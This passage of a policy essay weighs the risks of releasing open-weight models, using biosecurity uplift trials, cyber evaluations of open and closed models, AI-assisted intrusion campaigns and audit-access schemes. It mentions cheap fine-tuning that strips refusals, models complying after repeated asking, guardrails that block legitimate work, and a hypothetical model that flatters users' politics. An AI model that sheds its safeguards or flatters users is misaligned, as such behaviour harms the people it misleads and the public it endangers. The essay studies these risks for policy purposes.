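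OpenAI questioned whether the strict standard suits an early-warning test. Scientists correct for multiple comparisons to avoid reporting effects that don't exist, but for an early warning, missing a real effect could do far more harm than a false alarm. This is a reason to look at the size of an estimate and the range around it, but not to treat every small gain as real.

OpenAI's experiment also found that participants with GPT-4 took 20 to 30 minutes a question, no less than those without it, which counts against Gopal and colleagues' idea that models make the research much quicker. Detailed dangerous information was easier to find online than OpenAI had expected, and it inferred that attackers are more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise than by a lack of information. Bommasani and colleagues had argued the same a month earlier. The participants did no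 laboratory work, so the experiment could not test that inference.

### One experiment, two readings

Kapoor and colleagues cite both January 2024 studies as finding that language models do not "significantly increase" access to the information an attacker needs, compared with the internet. This is correct if "significantly" is meant statistically, but a policymaker could easily take it to mean that any increase is small, and neither experiment was large enough to show that. *Enhancing biosecurity with language models*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites OpenAI's experiment among evaluations in which AI improved people's planning, "at least to some extent". OpenAI's own conclusion falls between these two accounts, saying that GPT-4 may help experts find such information but that the gain was too small to be conclusive.

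A forum post also changed the meaning of RAND's result. Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference, but the post was titled *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*. The poster did warn that the method is sensitive to who is on each team.

People can accept the same results and still disagree about whether to release a model, because they start from different defaults. Those who would publish a model unless someone shows harm will note that neither experiment showed it, while those who would withhold a model until someone shows it is safe will note that neither experiment could have shown safety.

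### Anthropic's forecast and the safeguards of 2025

Anthropic's 2023 warning, which Seger and colleagues relied on, contained both a finding and an implied forecast that serious effects could come by 2025 or 2026. Enough time has passed to check that forecast.

*Bioweapons*, an online research summary, reports that Anthropic activated its level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because of concerns about biological risks. Seger and colleagues had expected models to become dangerous enough at that level to justify withholding their weights. The summary also reports that OpenAI's o3 ranked in the 94th percentile among expert virologists. OpenAI also adopted precautionary safeguards that year.

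The timing fits the forecast well, but the safeguards are only weak confirmation of it. Anthropic had predicted that models would help people do things they could not otherwise do. It adopted the safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer rule this out, which does not show that it had happened. Anthropic also judged for itself whether its model needed the protections, and Eiras and colleagues had already accused market leaders of exaggerating risk. However, protections that block biological questions also inconvenience paying customers doing legitimate research, so a company has some reason not to adopt them for show.

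*Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) lists real-time content classification among Anthropic's safeguards. A classifier is a separate program that screens requests and answers, and a developer can rely on it only while the model runs on servers the developer controls. If the companies were right that their 2025 models needed such protection, publishing the weights of an equally capable model would make that model available without it.

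The same paper mentions that Meta claimed a 98% refusal rate on biological weapons for Muse Spark. That figure is useful for judging a model Meta hosts, but it is weak evidence about the version of Muse Spark 1.2 whose weights Meta has promised to publish. The Base version of Llama 2 also refused nearly every open request for help with a weapon, and $200 of fine-tuning was enough to change that.

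### A trial in a laboratory

The three early studies tested what people could find out or plan. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether novices could do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour laboratory sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that represented the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received safety training and a goal for each task, but no protocols, and had to work out which materials to use.

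The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from. The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three central tasks.

| | Internet and models | Internet alone |
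|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Completed all three central tasks | 4 (5.2%) | 5 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the second came close (P = 0.059). Among participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded in cell culture, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference. Participants with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner. For molecular cloning, participants with models made their first requests for materials sooner, but they didn't request the right ones more often because the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials.

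Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that access to language models makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. Given their model and the data, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). They put the probability that the models helped at all at about 86%. They chose this analysis after seeing how few participants had succeeded, so it deserves less confidence than the main outcome, although it uses more of the data.

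Like the earlier trials, this one had low statistical power. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the other group to finish, but the actual rates were much lower. If language models really did double the odds of success, the trial had only a 36% chance of finding a statistically significant difference.

The study is still better evidence than anything available in 2024. Some of the models participants used, including o3, had done very well on written virology tests, yet access to them did not make novices competent in the laboratory. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single language model, which would make sense if much of the skill is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The results support the critics who had warned against treating test scores as a measure of danger.

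One result counts against the same critics' argument. More than half of the novices managed cell culture with only the internet, though it depends on practical knowledge that scientists usually pass on in person. A lack of laboratory skill therefore held people back less on this task than experts had assumed, but it still stopped almost everyone from completing the sequence.

The results apply to novices with a few hours' training in using mid-2025 models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst case, since both models and people's skill with them are improving. The researchers also supplied a working laboratory and the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain, often without alerting people responsible for detecting such attempts. Industry paid for part of the trial through the Frontier Model Forum, but Hong and colleagues say the funders had no authority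 over its design or conduct.

### How much a factor of 1.4 would matter

A risk multiplier means little without the baseline chance it multiplies. Suppose that attackers with only the internet have a 0.5% chance of causing the hypothetical $20 billion disaster used earlier to illustrate the release rule. For simplicity, suppose also that closed models with safeguards add nothing to that chance, and that the trial's figures for single tasks apply to whole attacks, which is a generous assumption.

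| Effect of a model without safeguards | Chance of disaster | Change in expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 times (bottom of the interval) | 0.37% | $26 million less |
| 1.4 times (central estimate) | 0.70% | $40 million more |
| 2.62 times (top of the interval) | 1.31% | $162 million more |

If the starting chance, meaning the chance without any model, were 0.01%, all the changes would be fifty times smaller. Openly releasing the very capable model in the earlier example added $200 million in benefits, so on these numbers even the top of the interval would not justify withholding it. With a starting chance of 1%, the top of the interval would add $324 million in expected harm, enough to justify withholding the model. None of the studies estimated the starting chance, which affects the result as much as the multiplier does.

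### What each side can claim, and the missing trial

People who defend open release can point out that none of the experiments with an internet-only group reported a statistically significant gain in its main results. The only one of these experiments to test novices in a laboratory found significant gains on just one task, cell culture. These findings do not show that the added risk is zero, or that results for 2025 models will hold for later ones. People who favour restrictions can point out that anybody with the weights can remove a model's safeguards cheaply, that the best estimates from OpenAI in 2024 and from Hong and colleagues both lean towards a real benefit, and that two leading developers came to think extra protection was necessary. But nobody has shown that a model lets novices do what they otherwise could not, so there is no basis for saying that Anthropic's forecast has come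 true in the sense that mattered.

To decide on an open release, a developer needs to compare how people do with the internet alone, with a closed model whose safeguards are on, and with a model whose safeguards have been removed. Neither side has this comparison, because each experiment left out at least one of these groups.

| Experiment | Internet alone | Model with safeguards | Model without safeguards |
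|---|---|---|---|
| Gopal and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes |
| Mouton and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI, experts | Yes | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, students | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes, with classifiers off |

Only Gopal and colleagues used an open-weight model, and it was from 2023. OpenAI's tests before its 2025 open-weight release measured what the models could do, so they don't show how much the models would help a person working in a laboratory.

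A trial that could settle the question would randomly assign people to use the internet alone, a closed model, or a current open-weight model fine-tuned to remove its refusals. If the open-weight group did clearly better than both of the others, the result would supply the evidence that Seger and colleagues' argument for withholding comparable models lacked in 2023. If it did about as well as the internet group, and the trial was large enough to rule out a meaningful gain, developers would have little reason to withhold such a model on biological grounds. If it beat the internet group but did no better than the closed-model group, perhaps because people had learned to get around the closed model's safeguards, language models would be adding risk whether or not anyone published the weights, and restricting only open models would miss much of that risk.

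Such a trial would need roughly 315 people per group, or more than 900 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, assuming the 6.6% baseline success rate of Hong and colleagues' internet group. A trial that measured how far people progress through each task would need fewer, because nearly everyone makes some progress. The participants should also include people with some training in biology, since the experts gained more than the students in OpenAI's experiment and an attacker might not be a novice.

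The two sides would also have to agree beforehand on how large a gain is too large. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that nobody knew what increase in access to information would be dangerous, and two years later Hong and colleagues still found no consensus on what counts as a meaningful benefit to novices. Without an agreed threshold, a precise estimate of 1.4 would not settle the dispute, because one side would call it modest and the other an avoidable 40% increase in the chance of a catastrophe.

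## Cyberattacks: whether open release favors attackers or defenders

Cyberattacks are common, unlike biological attacks, and defenders can use the same AI models as attackers. An open release could therefore help attackers a great deal and still improve overall security if it helped defenders more. International relations scholars call this comparison the offense-defense balance. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) applied it to the publication of research, and Seger et al. and Kapoor et al. both cite that paper.

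### Five factors

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing about the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed from computer security. OpenAI called its staged release an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. One of two Brown University students who replicated the model objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, while OpenAI was taking several. Shevlane and Dafoe asked when the comparison with software holds, and listed the things that decide it. Seger and colleagues take over their five factors but compare software with models only briefly. Worked through one at a time, for a missing check in a web server and for a kind of request that makes a published model drop its refusals, the factors come out like this:

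1. Whether attackers or defenders would have the knowledge anyway. Hackers find software flaws all the time, so announcing one often tells them little. Hardly any of them could train a highly capable model, so publishing the weights gives them something new, including the means to look for its weak points undisturbed.
2. Their capacity to use it. Turning a software flaw into a working attack takes skill, unless somebody has published the attack too. Once one person has found a request that defeats a model's refusals, others can simply copy it. Meanwhile a web server's maintainers can usually repair it themselves, while repairing a large model takes specialists and a lot of computing power.
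3. Resources for finding a fix. Disclosure of a software flaw alerts the maker and any volunteers. Publishing a model also brings in outsiders, though few of them can afford long experiments on the largest models.
4. Whether a good fix exists. A software patch usually removes the flaw completely. Developers do not understand large models well enough to find the source of every fault, and a model cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from ones that an attacker has hidden in a document. Further training may only make the bad behaviour rarer.
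5. The cost of spreading the fix. Much software updates itself over the internet, and the owner of a website can repair it for every visitor at once. A copy of a model stays as it is until its holder replaces it, and some holders prefer the flawed version.

By these measures, a published model has more in common with door locks than with software. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems that offices and apartment buildings use. The only complete fix was for each building to stop using master keys. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing flaws was normal.

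Seger and colleagues leave out one part of Shevlane and Dafoe's framework. Shevlane and Dafoe thought researchers should ask what decision they want the whole field to make, rather than excuse a publication because others will soon publish the same thing or similar work is already out. This approach anticipates the boiling-frog objection to marginal risk and is stricter than Kapoor and colleagues' method.

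### Why the conclusion is tentative

Shevlane and Dafoe "tentatively argue" that publishing AI research will harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. Seger and colleagues cite them for a slightly stronger claim, that open release will probably tilt the balance towards attackers as models become more capable. They also call this conclusion tentative, because the balance depends on the model, how people use it and which components the developer publishes, and because better defences may appear.

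There is a further reason for doubt about cyberattacks. Shevlane and Dafoe argued mainly that AI misuse tends to exploit social habits, which nobody can patch. In their example, criminals committed fraud by imitating a chief executive's voice over the telephone. The fraud exploited people's trust in familiar voices, a habit they can hardly give up.

That argument mostly doesn't apply to break-ins. When somebody uses a published model to break into a company's network, the model is the attacker's tool and the flaw is usually in ordinary software, a case Shevlane and Dafoe thought favoured defenders. So releasing a model may help network security more than it harms it, even if the model's own faults are nearly impossible to repair. Finding out requires asking the five questions again about the software under attack.

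### Two models and one piece of code

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied their six steps to automated vulnerability detection, which uses software to find security flaws in other software. They treat writing malicious software as a separate threat that needs its own analysis. Attackers begin with an advantage because they need only one flaw, while defenders have to deal with all of them. But both sides had automated tools long before language models, and organisations layer their defences so that one flaw does not expose the whole system.

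Kapoor's group knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for software flaws with an open model. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools that supposedly did this, but it was unclear whether the tools used open models. Keeping models closed would not clearly help, because an attacker's request to find flaws in code looks much the same as a maintainer's. Defenders could also use the models, and they have better access than attackers to the systems they protect. Google, for example, already used language models to explain what suspicious files do. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the current marginal risk of open models was low.

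As an illustration, they gave ChatGPT and the largest version of Llama 2 one short function from a recently disclosed vulnerability and asked each what security vulnerabilities it contained. Both identified that the code copied data without checking that it would fit. This shows that a closed model will answer such a question without objecting. It is very weak evidence of how well either model finds flaws, because somebody had already picked out the faulty function and the question implied that something was wrong with it. A real search covers a whole program, most of which is sound, so a tool that reports flaws everywhere is of little use.

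The stated assumptions matter more than the illustration. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By the end of 2026, there was evidence on all three.

### How far behind the open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can attack computer systems. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that two leading Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

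AISI tested models on 70 separate tasks and on a group of simulated networks. Some of the tasks suit a data analyst with little security knowledge, and others a specialist with ten years' experience. The main network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on the separate tasks. On the network, it got as far as Opus 4.5 (November 2025).

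DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the tasks. On the network it did worse than a closed model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber ability, so the headline range understates how far behind it was. However, AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

The lag between closed and open models depends a good deal on how it is measured. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April 2026, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Kimi K3 completed it in July, and its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights later that month. Measured by first success, the lag was therefore about three months. But CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested K3 jointly with AISI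 and reported that it succeeded in only one attempt out of ten, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven.

K3 was further behind at building exploits, which are working attacks on known flaws. CAISI tested K3 on 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. K3 never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any code, while the strongest closed models achieved it for 20 of the flaws on average. In *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, Irregular likewise found K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long attacks, but could not verify any solutions on its hardest set.

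Barry's later *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 is the best open-weight model on the cyber index kept by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The index combines different tests from those AISI used, so this estimate doesn't mean that the gap had widened since July.

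Kapoor's first assumption therefore holds, in that better tools than the open ones exist. The third is more doubtful. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the first of its models to reach the top cyber level in its safety framework. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, in every run they completed. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy had no route that its builders had deliberately left open. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time.

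AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the main reasons: no human or AI team responded to the intrusion, OpenAI's safeguards and one of Windows' protections were off, and a mistake in the network's set-up gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Even so, models went from always failing to always succeeding in one generation. When progress is that fast, a lead of a few months gives whoever has the newer model a bigger advantage.

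### Which defenders have the best tools

Defenders do not automatically have that advantage. OpenAI said it would limit Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Kapoor's first assumption is true of those testers, but a hospital or a town council gets a version with guardrails against cyberattacks. Such guardrails can interfere with legitimate work, as Hugging Face found in July 2026.

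Attackers who use open models face few such limits. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after being asked again a few times, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. Most organisations therefore have to choose between a stronger closed model that may refuse and a weaker open one that won't, which attackers can get just as easily. Removing open models would hurt those organisations too, unless closed developers gave many more of them unrestricted access.

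Open models are also cheap. AISI put the cost of a long run on one of its networks at about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lower cost helps a small charity check its website for security flaws, but it also helps an attacker who tries a thousand websites and can accept failing on most of them.

### Documented attacks

The best-documented campaign that relied on a developer of open-weight models took place in October 2026. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports the security company CrowdStrike's findings on hackers it calls Vapor Panda. In under two weeks, they targeted more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American semiconductor and defence organisations. CrowdStrike confirmed activity inside nine of them. The hackers mainly used DeepSeek to run their attacks, along with a second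 commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person gave the instructions.

This attack is not clear evidence against open weights. The hackers used ARTEX, a program that gives a language model tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. Its documentation suggests that it also works with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report also did not establish whether the group ran a downloaded copy of DeepSeek or used the company's hosted service. If it used the service, publishing the weights made no difference to the attack.

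Price may have mattered more. CrowdStrike counted about 1.4 billion input tokens (the units of text developers charge for) in a single intrusion. At the prices in AISI's July comparison, that would cost very roughly $17 with DeepSeek V4-Pro and $1,200 with Claude Opus 4.6. A government-backed group can afford either, but a petty criminal might not be able to afford Claude.

ARTEX shows how hard it is to take back a publication. An anonymous user posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026 as a security testing tool and withdrew it in October because of misuse. By late November the security company Infrawatch had still found more than 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*. The article also cites the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, which found that the tool lets criminals with few resources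 carry out complex attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe had predicted that publication would most help people who could apply a piece of knowledge but could not have produced it. They called this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and a tool that applies most of the knowledge for its users extends the zone to people with much less skill.

Established hackers also use ARTEX. Microsoft observed several Chinese and North Korean state groups using it, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). One group went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in less than three hours. But Microsoft found no new attack techniques in ARTEX, and by default the program doesn't hide its activity, so defenders who watch their logs can spot it. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agreed that such tools give up stealth for speed, but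 warned that later ones may not.

Several governments also reported AI-assisted attacks that autumn. The European Commission detected one on 22 October and had restored most of the affected applications by 19 November, according to WXXI News' *Canadian government detects suspected AI-assisted cyberattack* (2026). Investigators reportedly found ARTEX there too. Canada disclosed a breach of its export permit system. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, blamed AI for an attack that took welfare and pension services offline, but he gave no details (Martin, *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, 2026). These accounts are evidence that AI is helping attackers, but they don't identify the models, so they don't show that open weights are helping them.

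The reports on ARTEX also don't establish that any of its attacks depended on something the attacker couldn't have gotten from a closed model. In 2024 Kapoor and colleagues found no successful misuse of open models to search for vulnerabilities. By late 2026 there was serious misuse of AI in cyberattacks, but the marginal risk of open weights was still mostly unmeasured.

### How fast defenders patch

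Kapoor's second assumption, that defenders would invest in the new tools, seems the weakest of the three. The NCSC stressed that the AI-assisted attacks it saw in autumn 2026 were not exploiting new weaknesses. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reports that Canada's government likewise called many of the techniques and vulnerabilities well known, and said AI leaves organisations less time to respond. If fixes for those weaknesses already existed, the attacks succeeded because organisations had not applied them.

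In a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity centre, the AI tool ARTEX took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). In 2025, some attackers claimed to have used an earlier AI tool, HexStrike, against flaws in a widely used network product within hours of their disclosure, according to iTnews, though its report included no confirmation. Shevlane and Dafoe had described software as a favourable case for defenders partly because its makers can often write a patch within weeks, but that is a long time if attackers need only hours.

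This evidence bears on the fifth factor, how hard it is to spread a fix. Shevlane and Dafoe were right that software makers can send out patches easily, but many organisations run old systems that do not update automatically or cannot be updated without breaking something else.

### What a few months are worth

A hypothetical example shows how much the lag of open models behind closed ones helps defenders in these conditions. Suppose a new closed model lets a software maker find a serious flaw that nobody could find before. The maker takes one month to find the flaw and another to write the patch, and users then begin to install it. In one group, such as people whose browsers update themselves, half of the remaining users install the patch every month. In the other, such as factories with old control systems, half do so every six months. If open models lag by L months and half of a group's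 remaining users install the patch every h months, the share still exposed when an equally capable open model appears is 0.5 raised to the power (L − 2)/h.

| Lag of the open model | Still exposed, fast updaters | Still exposed, slow updaters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 4 months | 25% | 79% |
| 7 months | 3% | 56% |
| 10 months | 0.4% | 40% |

For software that updates itself, a seven-month lag removes nearly all the danger from this flaw, much more than a four-month lag does. For old systems, even a ten-month lag leaves two-fifths exposed. More time would help them less than replacing or disconnecting them. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised British organisations to take legacy systems offline.

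The lag runs from when software makers get the strong model, which may be some time after its developer has it. If a maker had to wait three months for access, a seven-month lag would shrink to four, and the exposed share of fast updaters would rise from 3% to 25%. A developer that restricts a powerful model to a few testers therefore uses up some of the time that withholding the weights was meant to provide, unless the testers include the people who maintain widely used software.

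The first row of the table shows what would happen if the leading developer published its weights on the day of release. People might find the flaw sooner because more of them would be looking, but they wouldn't install the patch any sooner. This supports Seger and colleagues' position that some models should stay closed "at least initially". It also gives a reason to reconsider later, because withholding the weights protects far fewer systems once patches have spread.

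OpenAI began offering GPT-6 Astra to selected customers in September 2026. If AISI's four-to-seven-month lag also held for this model, an open-weight model of similar cyber ability would appear between January and April 2027. AISI warned in July that its measurements do not predict whether open models will reproduce the large jumps that closed models had made since April, so the wait could be longer.

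## Whether staged and restricted access can replace open release

Seger and colleagues' case for withholding some models depends heavily on how good the alternatives to open release are. They propose staged release, outside audits, research APIs, vetted downloads, public bounties and an independent body to allocate access. Some of these had already been tried by 2023, and a few outsiders have since gained deeper access to the leading models.

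### Staged release and the number of fixes

Seger and colleagues describe staged-release impact testing, in which a developer offers a small version of a model through an API, watches how people use and misuse it, fixes the problems and then offers a larger version. This lets the developer learn from real users and gives everyone else time to adapt. But people who would benefit must wait, and competitors who skip the process can take the developer's customers unless regulation requires the whole industry to follow it.

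Seger and colleagues treat a need for many fixes between stages as a sign against open release. They don't say how many is too many, and the number matters less than where each fix is made. Filters on the developer's servers and trained refusals give little protection once people have the weights, but material removed from the training data stays out unless somebody trains the model on it. Releasing a model after ten changes to its training data may therefore be safer than releasing one after adding a single filter, if that filter is all that stops the model from helping with a weapon. It would be more useful for the developer to consider what would have happened during each stage without each fix.

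Seger and colleagues write that larger models can show abilities that smaller versions lack, and that users sometimes discover new abilities many months after release. Both possibilities limit what developers can learn from staged release. Releasing a small model without problems is therefore weak evidence that the next larger one can be released safely.

### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 is the best-known staged release. OpenAI announced the model in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared people would use the larger ones for fake news, impersonation and spam. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions on a scale of 10.

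| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest version, since it was barely more convincing than the one people already had.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation between stages of GPT-2's release. Solaiman, who later drew up the gradient of release, worked at OpenAI at the time. The company also shared the larger versions early with research groups at four institutions, under a non-commercial agreement or through a secure interface. It found people discussing misuse of GPT-2 but no direct misuse. Those people showed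 little technical understanding, and their discussions had declined by mid-May. In August, OpenAI called staged release combined with sharing among partners a likely foundation of responsible publication.

Days after the announcement, Howard (2019) reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* that academics who work on language had reacted largely negatively. Some claimed that OpenAI had no reason to withhold the model except to attract press attention. The nine months that followed can't settle whether the staged release was needed, because the record would look the same whether staging prevented harm or GPT-2 was harmless all along.

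OpenAI could monitor public forums, but it could not see what well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers were doing, and it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that misuse was possible by fine-tuning the model to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

Unlike in Seger and colleagues' version of staged release, OpenAI published GPT-2's weights at every stage. It could therefore learn what people do when they can alter a model, but only from a weaker model than the next one. A developer that keeps every stage behind an API learns how people use the strong model, but not what they would do with its weights. Doing both at once would be more informative. Meta came close to this in August 2026, when it published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer while selling access to its Muse Spark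 models.

Before OpenAI had finished its staged release of GPT-2, Brown University students replicated the model and published their version, partly to show that it could be done. A student at the Technical University of Munich also made a copy but decided against publishing it after talking to researchers. Others released larger language models between August and November. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway, mainly to give the field an example of a complete staged release, and by the end the delay served that purpose more than it provided protection.

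### What auditors can learn from questions alone

Seger and colleagues also want developers to give outside auditors early access. Their example is the Alignment Research Center, which tested GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before its release, mostly by using prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Such prompting requires only query, or "black-box", access, which lets auditors send inputs and read outputs.

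*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that query access is too little. Benjamin Bucknall and Alan Chan co-wrote both this paper and the Seger paper, so it does not come from the opposing camp. Its basic point is that an auditor can use queries to prove that a failure exists, but not to prove that there are none. If, hypothetically, one request in a million makes a model do something dangerous, an auditor who sends 100,000 random requests has less than a 10% chance of seeing it happen. If the model then answers 100 million requests a day, it will happen about 100 times a day.

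Auditors can search for problems far better with access to a model's internals than with queries alone. They can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad output, and fine-tune the model to see whether it has hidden dangerous abilities. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters its users' politics. With queries alone, an auditor can only collect answers and look for flattery. With internal access, the auditor can check whether anything inside the model distinguishes a conservative user from a liberal one. If nothing does, the model is unlikely to treat them differently.

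An auditor limited to queries also can't test a service's filters separately from the model behind them. This matters a great deal to a developer considering open release, because the filters stay on its servers when the model is released. If the service refuses a request for help with a weapon, the auditor needs to know whether the refusal came from the model or a filter.

Casper and colleagues distinguish several kinds of access. The table simplifies their comparison, and its last row applies the same scheme to open-weight release.

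| Access | Send queries | Search, inspect and fine-tune using internals | See data, methods and internal tests | Copy the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Yes | No | No | No |
| Grey-box | Yes, with some internal information | No | No | No |
| De facto white-box | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| White-box | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside-the-box | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open-weight release | Yes | Yes | Only if the developer publishes them | Yes |

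The paper doesn't amount to an argument for open release because of the third row, de facto white-box access, which lets auditors run any technique they like on the developer's servers without receiving the weights. Developers could also host auditors on site, as nuclear operators host the International Atomic Energy Agency's more than 300 inspectors. Confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors would further reduce the risk of leaks. Casper and colleagues think employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because companies regularly recruit researchers from their competitors.

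An interface for this kind of access is still hard to build. Some internal information looks harmless but would let a user reconstruct the weights, so a developer will sometimes have good reason to refuse a request, and somebody must judge whether a refusal is justified. One proposal is to give auditors a complete mock model for developing their tests, then run the finished tests on the real one. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that designing a comprehensive, flexible and secure interface was an open area of research.

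*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it tests how the system behaves in practice and carries less risk than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since setting a minimum does not rule out requiring more. Query access may be enough to judge a low-risk service that will stay on its developer's servers, but it is not enough to decide whether to publish weights, because people who download them will be able to use the model in ways the auditor could not.

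### Research that relied on open models

Researchers want access for many purposes besides auditing. Kapoor and colleagues list 11 papers that relied on open models such as GPT-2, LLaMA, Llama 2 and BLOOM. They include work on:

- how little fine-tuning it takes to remove a model's safety training
- attacks that researchers developed on open models and that also worked on closed ones
- watermarks for machine-written text
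- cheaper ways to fine-tune models
- medical models, and comparisons between language models and brain recordings

The list of 11 papers is good evidence that research would suffer if developers stopped publishing weights altogether, but weaker evidence that they must publish the most capable models. One of the papers traces the internal components of the small version of GPT-2 to explain how it performs a particular language task. The attacks that transferred to closed models are an even better example, since researchers learned something important about the leading systems by working on less capable ones. Weights were also not always enough, and Kapoor and colleagues attribute three of the papers to access to other materials, such as training data and intermediate versions of a model.

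Seger and colleagues accept that some safety research needs deep access. Testing a model's answers may require only an ordinary API, but research on aligning a model with people's values usually involves fine-tuning it, and research on its inner workings requires nearly full access. In 2023 they doubted that publishing the largest models would help much with research on inner workings, because the techniques were not yet practical at that scale. Better techniques could remove that reason for doubt even if the risks stayed the same.

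Seger and colleagues propose replacing open release with a research API that would give trusted researchers more freedom to fine-tune models and more information than customers get. To explain why an ordinary API falls short, they describe researchers who wanted to measure the effect of training models to follow instructions. OpenAI sold access to models with and without this training, but the researchers left these models out of the comparison because they could not find out whether the models differed in any other way.

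A research API could solve that problem if the developer disclosed enough. But the developer could still limit what data researchers use and how far they can fine-tune a model, whether for safety or to protect its business. It could also retire a model that others need to repeat an experiment.

### Vetted downloads, plugins and bounties

Gated download comes closest to open release. The developer gives the weights and training code to chosen recipients, who run the model on their own hardware. Seger and colleagues would apply a "know-your-customer" rule, under which the developer checks and records each recipient's intended use, past activities and funding. They would also put a unique fingerprint in each copy where possible. A fingerprint could help identify who leaked a copy, but the developer still couldn't recall it.

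The more people a developer approves, the more likely a leak becomes. If each recipient has a 0.5% chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is about 10% with 20 recipients (1 − 0.995²⁰) and 63% with 200. Restricted access can therefore work for a few partners but is unlikely to work for a whole research community. Seger and colleagues suggest giving the weights only to researchers whose work requires them. Meta approved applicants for the first LLaMA far more freely, and the weights leaked in about a week.

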